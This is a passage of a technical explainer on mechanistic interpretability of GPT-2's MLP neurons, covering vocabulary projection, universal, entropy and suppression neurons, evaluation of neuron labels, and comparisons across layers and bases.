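A layer's top token can differ from that of every one of its values, as it did on at least 68% of inputs in the Wikipedia model. Suppose, for example, that two neurons are active and their contributions give these scores:

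| | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The top token is "cat" for one of these neurons and "dog" for the other, but the sum of their values gives "horse" the highest score. In a trained layer the sum has hundreds of sizeable terms, and a token that scores moderately high in many values can end up with a higher total than the top token of any single value.

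So you can't tell whether a layer is promoting "Paris" by checking whether an active neuron's value has "Paris" at the top. To find out why a layer favours a token w, with embedding e_w, it's better to sort the neurons by their contributions to that token's score, mᵢ(vᵢ·e_w), than to search their top tokens. Both neurons in the table would then show up as causes of "horse".

In the exceptions, where at least one value shared the layer's top token, the word to predict was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns on their own. If so, the neurons easiest to read this way may also be among the least interesting.

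### How the residual stream refines the prediction

The model adds the layer's output to the residual stream, so that output isn't the model's prediction either. Projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary, a technique now called the logit lens, gives a running guess at the next token. In the Wikipedia model, this guess already matched the final prediction in the bottom few layers for about a third of inputs, and the share rose quickly from layer 10 onwards.

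Geva and colleagues compared the top-scoring token of the residual stream before and after each MLP layer. In the large majority of cases the top token stayed the same, although the MLP layer's own output usually scored a different token highest. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the token that the MLP layer's output scored highest. More often it was a third token. For example, suppose the residual stream gives tokens A, B and C the scores 5, 4.5 and 1, and the MLP layer adds −1, 0 and 2. The new scores are 4, 4.5 and 3, so B replaces A as the top token, even though the layer's output scored C highest.

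The researchers conjecture that MLP layers may sometimes block the leading candidate in this way. They also examined 100 cases where the last MLP layer changed the prediction. In 66, the new word was unrelated in meaning to the old one ("people" became "same"), and in 34 it was related ("later" became "earlier"). A label for the layer's output is therefore not enough to describe its effect, which also depends on what the residual stream already contains.

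### Carrying the method to GPT-2

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied vocabulary projection to GPT-2 Small and to the same Wikipedia model. They call each term mᵢvᵢ in the MLP sum a sub-update. Adding one sub-update to a residual stream vector x multiplies each token's weight in the softmax by its own factor:

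p(w) ∝ exp(e_w·x) × exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ)

With a score e_w·vᵢ of 0.5 and an activation of 2, the token's weight grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The softmax then divides by the total, so the token's probability rises only if its factor is larger than the average factor, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The paper treats every positive score as raising a token's probability, which isn't quite right, because a value that gave every token the same positive score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

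The formula also leaves out GPT-2's final LayerNorm. To test whether this matters, Geva and colleagues projected each value with and without normalising it first. The two lists of 30 top tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average (shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list), so normalising changes a fair number of the top tokens but probably not their theme.

Annotators then looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of ten values per layer, for a total of 120 values in GPT-2 Small and 160 in the Wikipedia model. A pattern had to fit at least four tokens. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein". The annotators also labelled complete MLP outputs and random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern.

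| Projected vector | GPT-2 Small | Wikipedia model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values of single neurons | 37% | 55% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% |
| Complete MLP outputs | 46% | 39% |
| Complete MLP outputs, not counting common function words and punctuation | 12% | 20% |

The 37% is a share of tokens, not of neurons. In an average GPT-2 value, about 11 of the 30 top tokens fitted a pattern, so most remain unexplained so far. The gap between values and random vectors is wider for patterns of meaning alone, which covered 25% of tokens for GPT-2's values and 4% for random vectors. Annotators may have missed some patterns. They spent 8.5 minutes on each vector and found the task hard, partly because many GPT-2 tokens are fragments of words.

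Complete outputs look more readable than values only because so many of their top tokens are function words and punctuation. When those tokens are excluded, complete outputs are less readable than GPT-2's random vectors. This agrees with the composition result in the Wikipedia model, where the labels of the many individual terms don't describe their sum.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLP layers select a token by raising its score or by lowering its rivals' scores. In each layer of GPT-2 Medium, they took the ten largest sub-updates, measured by |mᵢ| times the length of vᵢ. When a layer moved the eventual prediction into first place for good, these sub-updates gave that token an average score of 1.3. When a layer displaced the leading token, they gave the displaced token an average of only 0.1, so leading tokens seem to lose their place mostly because others overtake them. The individual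 scores varied widely, though. Even for displaced tokens, the highest of the ten scores averaged 4.0 and the lowest −3.6.

In GPT-2, the ten largest sub-updates usually made up only about 5% of the summed sizes of all sub-updates in a layer, so a list of the top ten leaves out most of what the layer writes. Some of the ten also had negative activations. These are always small in GPT-2, but a sub-update with a negative activation can still be among the largest if its value vector is long enough, and it then lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of that value's list.

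### Turning values up: the toxicity experiment

If a value's top tokens describe what the neuron writes, raising the neuron's activation should push the model's text toward those tokens. Geva and colleagues searched the projections for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten values, which took less than five minutes. One had "thank", "thanks" and "apologies" near the top, and another had "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". They fixed the activations of the ten neurons at 3, a high setting, while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts known to produce very toxic text. The model was apparently GPT-2 Medium, since one of the chosen neurons is number 4,061 and GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 neurons per layer.

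The share of continuations that an automatic rater classed as toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. An existing method that lowers the probability of undesired words reduced the toxic share to 37.2%, with a perplexity of 23.9, and a list of banned words reduced it to 46.9%.

Turning up ten values drawn at random from those whose top tokens the rater scored as harmless reduced toxicity only to 52.7%, so the content of the projections mattered, not just the high activation. The experiment shows that the chosen values can steer the text when someone forces them on. Showing that these neurons normally keep GPT-2's text polite would require lowering their natural activations and finding more toxicity.

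The other application in the paper, stopping the computation early, used only the Wikipedia model. The researchers grouped similar values into clusters and noted which clusters the ten largest sub-updates in each layer came from. They stopped the computation when this pattern resembled that of earlier examples whose prediction had already settled. The rule gave the full model's prediction 94.1% of the time and skipped 20% of the layers on average. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream did about as well, giving the same prediction 94.4% of the time and skipping 18.8% of the layers. The dominant neurons in a layer are evidently a good sign of whether the prediction has settled, whether or not any label given to them is right. Stopping early would skip fewer layers in GPT-2 Medium, where 34% of the examples settled only in the last layer, compared with 15% in the Wikipedia model.

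### Projecting the keys as well

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) projected GPT-2 Medium's keys onto the vocabulary too, without using a corpus. They reasoned that a key pointing towards certain tokens will match a residual stream that points towards the same tokens. For each neuron, they compared the top 100 tokens of the key with those of the value. Real pairs shared more tokens than pairs shuffled within the same layer. Shuffled pairs are a much better baseline than random tokens from the vocabulary, because they keep whatever all the neurons in a layer have in common.

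About 5% of the pairs overlapped by at least 15%, often on a topic such as months or organs of the body. High overlap shows a shared topic, but not the prediction that the memory reading proposes. A neuron that detects "press" and promotes "conference" would be an ideal memory and might have no overlap, so low overlap doesn't count against a neuron.

Dar and colleagues also ran the search in reverse. They averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked the values by their dot product with the average, and found values related to measurement. This is useful when you have a topic in mind and want candidate neurons, though the candidates still need testing.

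### What the strongest examples leave out

Each token in a text ends one prefix, so a corpus of more than 100 million tokens has more than 100 million prefixes, and 25 of them are about one in four million. A pattern that fits those 25 may not fit the prefixes that activate the neuron less strongly. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1,000 prefixes, of which 90% end with "press", and weakly active on 99,000, of which 10% do. The label "ends with 'press'" fits the strongly active prefixes well but covers only about 11% of all the active ones. If the strong activations average 5 and the weak ones 0.2, the weak ones account for about 80% of the neuron's total output.

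Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found something like this in Llama 3.2 3B. On news articles, the middle of one unit's range went with stories about computer chips, while values near its upper limit went with articles that mixed technology and business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, so reading only the top would give the wrong emphasis. They found similar separation between topics in versions of GPT-2 that they had trained further on classification tasks. However, their units were coordinates of each layer's hidden state, whose values followed a bell curve. GPT-2's MLP activations can't follow one because GELU has a lower limit, so it is an open question how large the problem is for them.

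The control is to sample from the whole range by dividing the activations into bands, reading some prefixes from each, and adding a completely random sample. OpenAI has already done much of this for GPT-2 XL. Its public records for each neuron include top examples, random samples from several quantiles, and a fully random sample, according to a copy of its notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. When the bands are combined, each must be weighted by how common it is, or the rare strong activations will again count for too much. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a related approach for vision models. They chose the most informative inputs for human raters and corrected for that choice, which cost about a thirtieth as much as sampling evenly.

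### Treating the label as a prediction

The 65% to 80% figure for the Wikipedia model is the share of strong activations that fit a named pattern. Nobody counted how often the pattern appears while the neuron is inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why both counts matter with an imaginary unit that responds to pictures of pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active on only the first three. The label "animal" fits all three, so it has perfect recall, as does the correct label "pet". But "animal" also fits the three pictures on which the unit is inactive, so its precision is only 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat. Dividing the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so this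 measure picks the correct label.

In 2023 OpenAI automated the reading of neurons from their strongest examples, covering all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, add that scores were lower in deeper layers and looked better when the test mixed top examples with random ones. But that mixture is among the methods that failed checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, which test whether a measure drops, as a good one should, when half of the correct labels are removed or wrong ones are added.

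Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but not "2001", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top-activating examples and five random ones. The random ones will almost never contain "2001", so the explanation can get a perfect score despite the mistake.

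The researchers therefore tested 300 explanations on new sentences, choosing from those that had scored at least 0.8. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted each explanation and checked whether the neuron responded to them. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to something in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 explanations, the original scores did not predict the new results (correlation −0.1).

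Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, which is a harsh standard for GPT-2, where a neuron at 0.01 writes almost nothing. A higher threshold might have improved recall, but it could not have removed any of the false alarms, because a neuron that stays below zero on "Thursday" also stays below any higher threshold. These false alarms occurred even though the neurons tested were the best-scoring 0.6%.

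Researchers labelling neurons should fix a label's wording before testing it, and test it on text they didn't use to write it. The counterexamples should be near misses. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that random text is a weak test of precision for labels of sparse autoencoder features, because almost any label can tell the triggers from unrelated sentences. For a "press" neuron, good counterexamples would be prefixes ending in "newspaper", "push" or "pressure".

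### Comparing neurons with random directions

People are good at finding patterns, so the patterns they find for a neuron should be compared with those they find in sentences chosen without one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how each set was chosen. BERT is a language model that reads text in both directions, and the "neurons" were coordinates of its final output, not of an MLP layer. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those that scored highest along a random direction, and 14% of those drawn at random.

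The 14% is reassuring because it means the annotators weren't seeing patterns everywhere. The 82% is a problem for interpreting a neuron from its strongest examples. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences that lie farthest in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A pattern shared by a neuron's strongest examples therefore shows that the model groups similar texts, but not that the neuron's direction is special.

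The patterns also depended on the text. One neuron's strongest examples were questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset, sentences with dates or historical events in another, and a third pattern in a collection of novels. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Geva and colleagues used only Wikipedia for the keys and didn't compare them with random directions, so their finding that every key had a pattern can't by itself support a claim about neurons in particular. In their later test on values, the values did clearly better than random vectors.

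You can run the control in GPT-2 by drawing random vectors with the same mean and spread as a layer's keys and computing their dot products with the same normalised inputs. You then collect the top 25 prefixes for each vector and mix these lists with the real neurons' lists before anyone reads them. It's worth repeating this on at least one other kind of text.

### A named pattern is still a correlation

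Even a label that passes all of these controls describes only when a neuron is active, and neurons with the same label can do different jobs. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might be preparing the model for a capital letter or counting sentences.

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether particular neurons causally carry a concept. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", then copying in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should make GPT-2 XL answer 2001. They tried two tasks for each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. On most tasks, neurons that they chose by the scores of GPT-4's explanations did no better than neurons they picked at random. Neurons that they chose for having high activations on the relevant tokens and low activations on the others did far better. In the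 first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched this pattern produced 80% of the effect.

So the MLP neurons mattered, but the labels were a poor way to find the right ones. That 20% is still well over a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer in the way that neuron's explanation implied.

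## How neuron findings change from layer to layer

In the Wikipedia model, shallow patterns dominated the lower layers, and values began to match the next word only from layer 11. How to interpret a neuron therefore depends partly on its layer. Gurnee and colleagues produced the most detailed map of GPT-2's neurons by depth. They looked for neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained from a different random initialization.

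### Neurons that recur across training runs

A network starts with random weights, so what neuron 500 will respond to isn't fixed in advance. If several training runs still produce a neuron that fires on the same inputs, that neuron is probably useful to the model and may be easier to interpret than most. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Small with one another, and did the same for GPT-2 Medium. The copies, labelled a to e, differed only in their random seed. They are Stanford replications, not OpenAI's own models, so a neuron number from the paper refers to an unrelated neuron in OpenAI's models.

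The researchers ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and computed the correlation between each neuron in model a and every neuron in the other four. Saving all the activations would have taken tens of terabytes per model, so they kept only running sums of the activations, their squares and their products, which are enough to calculate the correlations.

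A neuron's best correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because with 98,304 candidates in GPT-2 Medium, something will match fairly well by luck. The baseline therefore has to keep the information in the other model while removing its individual neurons. To build it, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation and makes every new coordinate a mixture of all the neurons in that layer. The excess correlation of a neuron is then

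excess = average over models b to e of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixed coordinate)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75, and the best mixed coordinates all reach 0.20. The excess is the average of the four correlations, 0.75, minus 0.20, which is 0.55. If the mixed coordinates reached 0.45, the excess would be only 0.30. The match with a single neuron would be less remarkable because many directions in the other models would follow the same pattern.

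Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is not based on any principle. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met it. They report this as 1.23%, although the counts give 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small.

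In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens and matching neurons against one other model at a time. The universal share rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. The threshold has a large effect on this share. At the three-quarter point, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.33% and one of 0.6 would have given 2.41%. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in layers 10 and 11 the figure was above 90%.

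A universal neuron's closest match in another model tends to lie at a similar depth, so training puts similar neurons in similar layers. But at least 95% of neurons had no close counterpart by the original measure, even though the models shared the same architecture and data. Those neurons may still be meaningful, because another run might divide the same function among several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless count the result as evidence against using single neurons to explain most of what the model does.

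### A map of neuron types

To sort the universal neurons into types, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, each based on a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit". A test's score is the fraction of the variance in a neuron's activation that the label explains. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 4, a label that marks the last two tokens explains all the variance and scores 1, while a label that marks only the last token scores 0.33.

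| Type | What the neuron responds to or does | Where it is most common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-token | Fires on one word or piece of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Fires at certain positions, whatever the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | Fires according to the token before the current one | Layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium |
| Syntax | Fires on features such as negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
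| Prediction | Raises the scores of a related set of tokens | Increasingly common after the midpoint |
| Suppression | Lowers the scores of a related set of tokens | The very end |

Layer numbers need to be read relative to the depth of the model. Layers 4 to 6 are about a fifth of the way up GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, but in the middle of GPT-2 Small.

GPT-2 may have single-token neurons, even though the embedding already identifies the token, partly because it has several tokens for the same common word, with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. Some of these neurons respond to a string only when it is a complete word, and others respond when it is part of a longer one. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons add detail that the embedding has no room for. Many have near-duplicates, so removing one may change little even if the model uses the information. A subgroup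 responds to single letters and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with them. The researchers found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

The map mostly describes universal neurons, a small minority in every layer. It also relies on automated tests, which can easily check whether a token contains a comma but not whether a passage is about medicine. Gurnee and colleagues did find many neurons for topics and contexts, including separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, but they expect their tests missed many others. Early layers may therefore look simpler than they are.

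### Context in the first layer

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found strong evidence that attention gives even layer 0 neurons in GPT-2 Small information about earlier words, and worked out some of that information almost entirely from the weights.

The difficulty is the softmax in attention. A head divides its score for each earlier token by the sum of its scores for all of them, so the weight on one word depends on the whole text. But six of the twelve heads in the first layer spread their attention widely, and their scores depend only weakly on which words are present. For these heads, the sum stays fairly stable within a text and is similar across most texts. If we treat it as a constant, the six heads' combined contribution to the input of neuron j is approximately

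Σᵢ pᵢ · c(j, xᵢ)

where pᵢ depends only on how far back token xᵢ is, and c(j, xᵢ) is a fixed score for that token and neuron. The heads then supply the neuron with a weighted count of the surrounding words. Gibson measured the constants on one ordinary "calibration text" and calculated the rest from the weights. This gives a list of the tokens anywhere in the vocabulary that push each neuron up or down.

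Tokens that push neuron 704 up include "British", "favour", "Labour" and "NHS", while tokens that push it down include "color", "mom", "baseball" and "Texas". The neuron evidently separates Commonwealth English from American English. It had not fired on the calibration text, so this label doesn't come from the few examples that activate it most strongly. The same method found neurons for astronomy, religious writing and computer code.

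Over 1,000 texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.9485 with the six heads' true contribution. It was less accurate when a text had an unusual share of common function words, as the Bible does. The test also replaced the current word with "the" and covered only the part of the input that comes from these heads, so we don't know how often neuron 704 fires in ordinary text or how the model uses it. Still, the common view that early layers handle words and later layers handle topics is too simple for GPT-2 Small.

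### Prediction and suppression in later layers

The evidence for prediction and suppression neurons is broader than for the other types because Gurnee and colleagues examined the output weights of every neuron in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium. They compared each neuron's value with the unembedding vector of every token, which gives about 50,000 similarities per neuron. For most neurons, these similarities are spread fairly evenly around zero. A prediction neuron has far higher similarities with a small group of tokens than with the rest, and a suppression neuron has far lower ones. One prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and one suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket.

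In all five copies of GPT-2, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, then suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. These models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the pattern probably isn't an artifact of GPT-2 using one matrix for both.

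Suppression neurons are easy to misread from activations alone. Neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year, so an analyst who saw only that correlation would conclude that they promote years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

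This changes Geva and colleagues' 2022 account, in which MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. Their near-zero average score for displaced tokens is compatible with suppression, because an average over ten neurons and every layer can be close to zero even when a few scores are strongly negative, particularly if those scores come mainly from the last layers.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layers have almost no direct effect on which tokens the model favours. In copy a of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 945 in layer 23, the final layer, has some of the largest weights in the model. Yet its value adds nearly the same amount to every token's logit, so judging by vocabulary projection, it would seem to do nothing. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron with weights this large is unlikely to be useless.

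This happens because the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. Suppose the stream, with its mean removed, has a length of 10, and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The new length is 20, so LayerNorm divides by twice as much. If the neuron's own vector barely affects the logits, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The order stays the same, but the probability of the top token falls from 0.87 to 0.67. Gurnee and colleagues named these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. When they fixed the neuron at high values, both LayerNorm's divisor and the entropy rose sharply. They also found a neuron in layer 22 that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

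Fixing a neuron at unusually high values doesn't show what it does on ordinary text. To test that in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set individual neurons in the last layer to their average activation. They measured the change in the model's loss once with LayerNorm free to respond and once with its divisor held at the original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the measurements barely differed. For six entropy neurons, much or most of the effect disappeared when the divisor was held fixed.

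Stolfo and colleagues also split the 768 dimensions of the residual stream into directions ordered by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The response is close to zero for roughly the last dozen, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, so they can increase the residual stream's norm without favouring any token. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats itself and the model could easily become overconfident about the next word, entropy neurons lower its confidence, which limits the loss from a wrong guess.

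Researchers have also described token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The top tokens for such a neuron might look like a collection of function words, but its role is to move the whole prediction towards or away from the general frequency of words.

### Neurons that turn attention heads down

Other neurons affect the prediction by changing what a later attention head does. A head's attention weights always add up to one, and heads often put most of their weight on the marker at the beginning of the text. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the vector it copies from that marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the marker does very little. If a head raises its attention to the marker from 20% to 80%, the contribution from all other tokens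 drops to a quarter of what it was.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons whose values would push a head's attention towards the marker. Neuron 3,594 in layer 4 had the highest score for head 0 in layer 5. They then removed only that neuron's contribution to the head's input. Where the neuron had been active, the head attended less to the marker and the norm of its output increased. You couldn't discover this from the neuron's top tokens, because an attention head, not the unembedding, reads the neuron's output.

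### Dead, token and position neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In most of the models, many neurons in the first half of the network were "dead", meaning they never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead, although some of these may respond only to very rare patterns. The second half had almost no dead neurons. GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, and the smaller OPT models had fewer dead neurons, so the 70% figure can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2.

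Many of the active neurons in the first half of the layers were token detectors. A neuron counted as one if it fired at least 95% of the time on each of one to five tokens, and those tokens made up at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together covered over 10,000 because each mostly detected tokens that the layers below had not.

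For over 80% of these neurons, the value pointed away from the tokens that triggered the neuron. A neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" but lowers the score of "weather" itself. This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one. The neuron fits the key-value memory reading well, since it detects a word and promotes likely continuations, but it also erases part of its input.

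Position neurons fit the key-value memory view less well. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons switch on and off over staggered ranges, so that together they cover every position in the text. They fire at the same positions in Wikipedia text, mathematics and code, and their values don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. Voita and colleagues argue that such neurons cast doubt on the key-value view. Gurnee and colleagues used the same method on GPT-2 and found similar neurons in its first three layers.

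A position neuron still has a key and a value, so the objection doesn't affect the algebra. But position neurons don't fit the stronger claim that keys match patterns in the text and values favour the tokens likely to come next. Entropy neurons and the neurons that turn down attention heads don't fit the second half of that claim either. None of these groups is large, so they are better grounds for denying that the claim holds for every neuron than for rejecting it altogether.

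Findings about depth do not generalise to every OPT model. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons and lacked the usual concentration of token detectors in its early layers. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the other OPT models apply it before, as GPT-2 does.

### How well GPT-4's explanations work at each depth

OpenAI's scores for its explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons may be a poor measure of how interpretable each layer is. The score is usually the correlation between a neuron's real and predicted activations. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average of about 0.15, which means the predictions account for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Bau Lab gives an average of 0.147 for layer 10, so a typical explanation is already poor a fifth of the way up the model.

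The best explanations come disproportionately from the early layers. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons there. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 explanations from this top group, so their finding that even high-scoring explanations contain many errors probably applies more to early neurons than late ones.

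The fall in scores with depth could mean that later neurons have no simple meaning, or that the method suits them badly, so a low average in layer 40 is weak evidence that its neurons are meaningless. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, but also notes that its explanations describe a neuron only in terms of the input text. This works naturally for a neuron that fires on the word "weather", but is awkward for a suppression neuron that fires whenever a year might come next, since many different texts can lead up to a year. The scores also depend on the model that writes the explanations and on its prompt. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a simpler prompt, its average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

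### Comparing layers

The length of the vector a neuron writes, |mᵢ| times the length of vᵢ, is a better basis for comparing neurons than activation alone. The lengths in this invented example are calculated after subtracting the mean of each vector's entries.

| | Neuron A, layer 2 | Neuron B, layer 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 6 | 2 |
| Length of value | 0.5 | 4 |
| Length of contribution | 3 | 8 |
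| Length of residual stream | 20 | 160 |
| Contribution as a share of the stream's length | 15% | 5% |

Neuron A has three times the activation of neuron B, but B writes a vector more than twice as long, so ranking them by raw activation gives the wrong order for how much each one writes. The order reverses again when we measure each vector relative to the residual stream, because B's vector has length 8 and the stream has length 160. Relative size matters because LayerNorm rescales the stream before the next layer reads it.

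For questions about a particular token w, the measure to use is the neuron's contribution to that token's score, mᵢ(vᵢ·e_w). In the comments on the LessWrong post *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, the researchers say they preferred dot products to cosine similarities because the dot product reflects the neuron's effect on the logits. They also accept a commenter's point that the scale of the input weights matters, since large input weights can make up for small output weights. The recorded activation mᵢ already reflects that scale. Even so, the size of a neuron's contribution may not match its effect on the prediction. An entropy neuron, for example, changes the prediction by writing a long vector whose dot products with the token embeddings are tiny.

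Researchers can find which neurons stand out at different depths by ranking each neuron against the others in its own layer. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they compared universal neurons with the rest, reporting every property as a percentile within the layer. A neuron whose contribution is larger than 99% of those in layer 2 is more unusual than one whose contribution is larger than 60% of those in layer 10, regardless of their raw values. Percentiles can't show which layer does more in total, because every layer has a top 1%.

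Raw average activations can be misleading when comparing layers. The scale of activations can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to their importance, and an average mixes how often neurons fire with how strongly. A GPT-2 neuron with an activation of −0.1 on 98% of tokens and 4.9 on the other 2% averages exactly zero, the same as a neuron whose activation is always zero. It's more informative to report how often neurons exceed a stated threshold and how large their contributions are when they do.

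Analysts should report results for every layer before making a claim about any one layer. Suppose an analyst tests each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers independently for an effect that doesn't exist, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time. The chance that at least one layer looks significant is 46%. For GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, it's 91%. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and testing it on another avoids this problem. A plot of all the layers is still useful, because the meaning of a 0.30 effect in layer 7 depends on whether neighbouring layers show 0.29 or 0.02.

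## Checking whether a finding depends on the basis

Analyses of MLP layers use three sets of directions, and a finding about one set doesn't carry over to the others. GPT-2's computation depends on the direction described by "neuron 300 is high" but not on the one described by "coordinate 300 is high", even though the two statements look alike.

| Directions | Number in GPT-2 Small | What fixes them |
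| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream coordinates | 768 | Nothing in the function the model computes, although training favours some of them |
| Neurons | 3,072 per layer | GELU acts on each one separately |
| Vocabulary directions | 50,257 | The unembedding computes one logit from each |

Each vocabulary direction is the column of the unembedding matrix that produces one token's logit. These directions aren't a basis in the strict sense, because there are more than 768 of them and a 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 linearly independent vectors.

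### Rotating the residual stream

You can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing what the model does if you also rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this as a step towards a method for compressing models.

Let Q be a 768 × 768 rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by Q: the token and position embeddings, the output matrices of attention and the MLP, and their output biases. Multiply everything that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the other side, including the unembedding E. The input biases stay as they are. Each stream vector x has now become xQ, and the MLP's input matrix W_in has become QᵀW_in, so the numbers that enter GELU are

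(xQ)(QᵀW_in) + b_in = xW_in + b_in

These numbers are unchanged, so every neuron keeps its original activation. The layer then writes mW_outQ + b_outQ, which is its old output rotated by Q. Attention works the same way, so the stream stays rotated until the unembedding, where QᵀE undoes the rotation.

Take a two-dimensional example, leaving LayerNorm aside, with the stream vector (3, 1) and a neuron whose key is (1, 0). Their dot product is 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 2.83) and (0.71, 0.71), and the dot product is still 1 + 2 = 3. The first coordinate of the stream was three times the second and is now half of it, but the neuron gets the same input. Which coordinate is larger therefore depends on the basis used to write the vector, and changing that basis doesn't change the model's behaviour.

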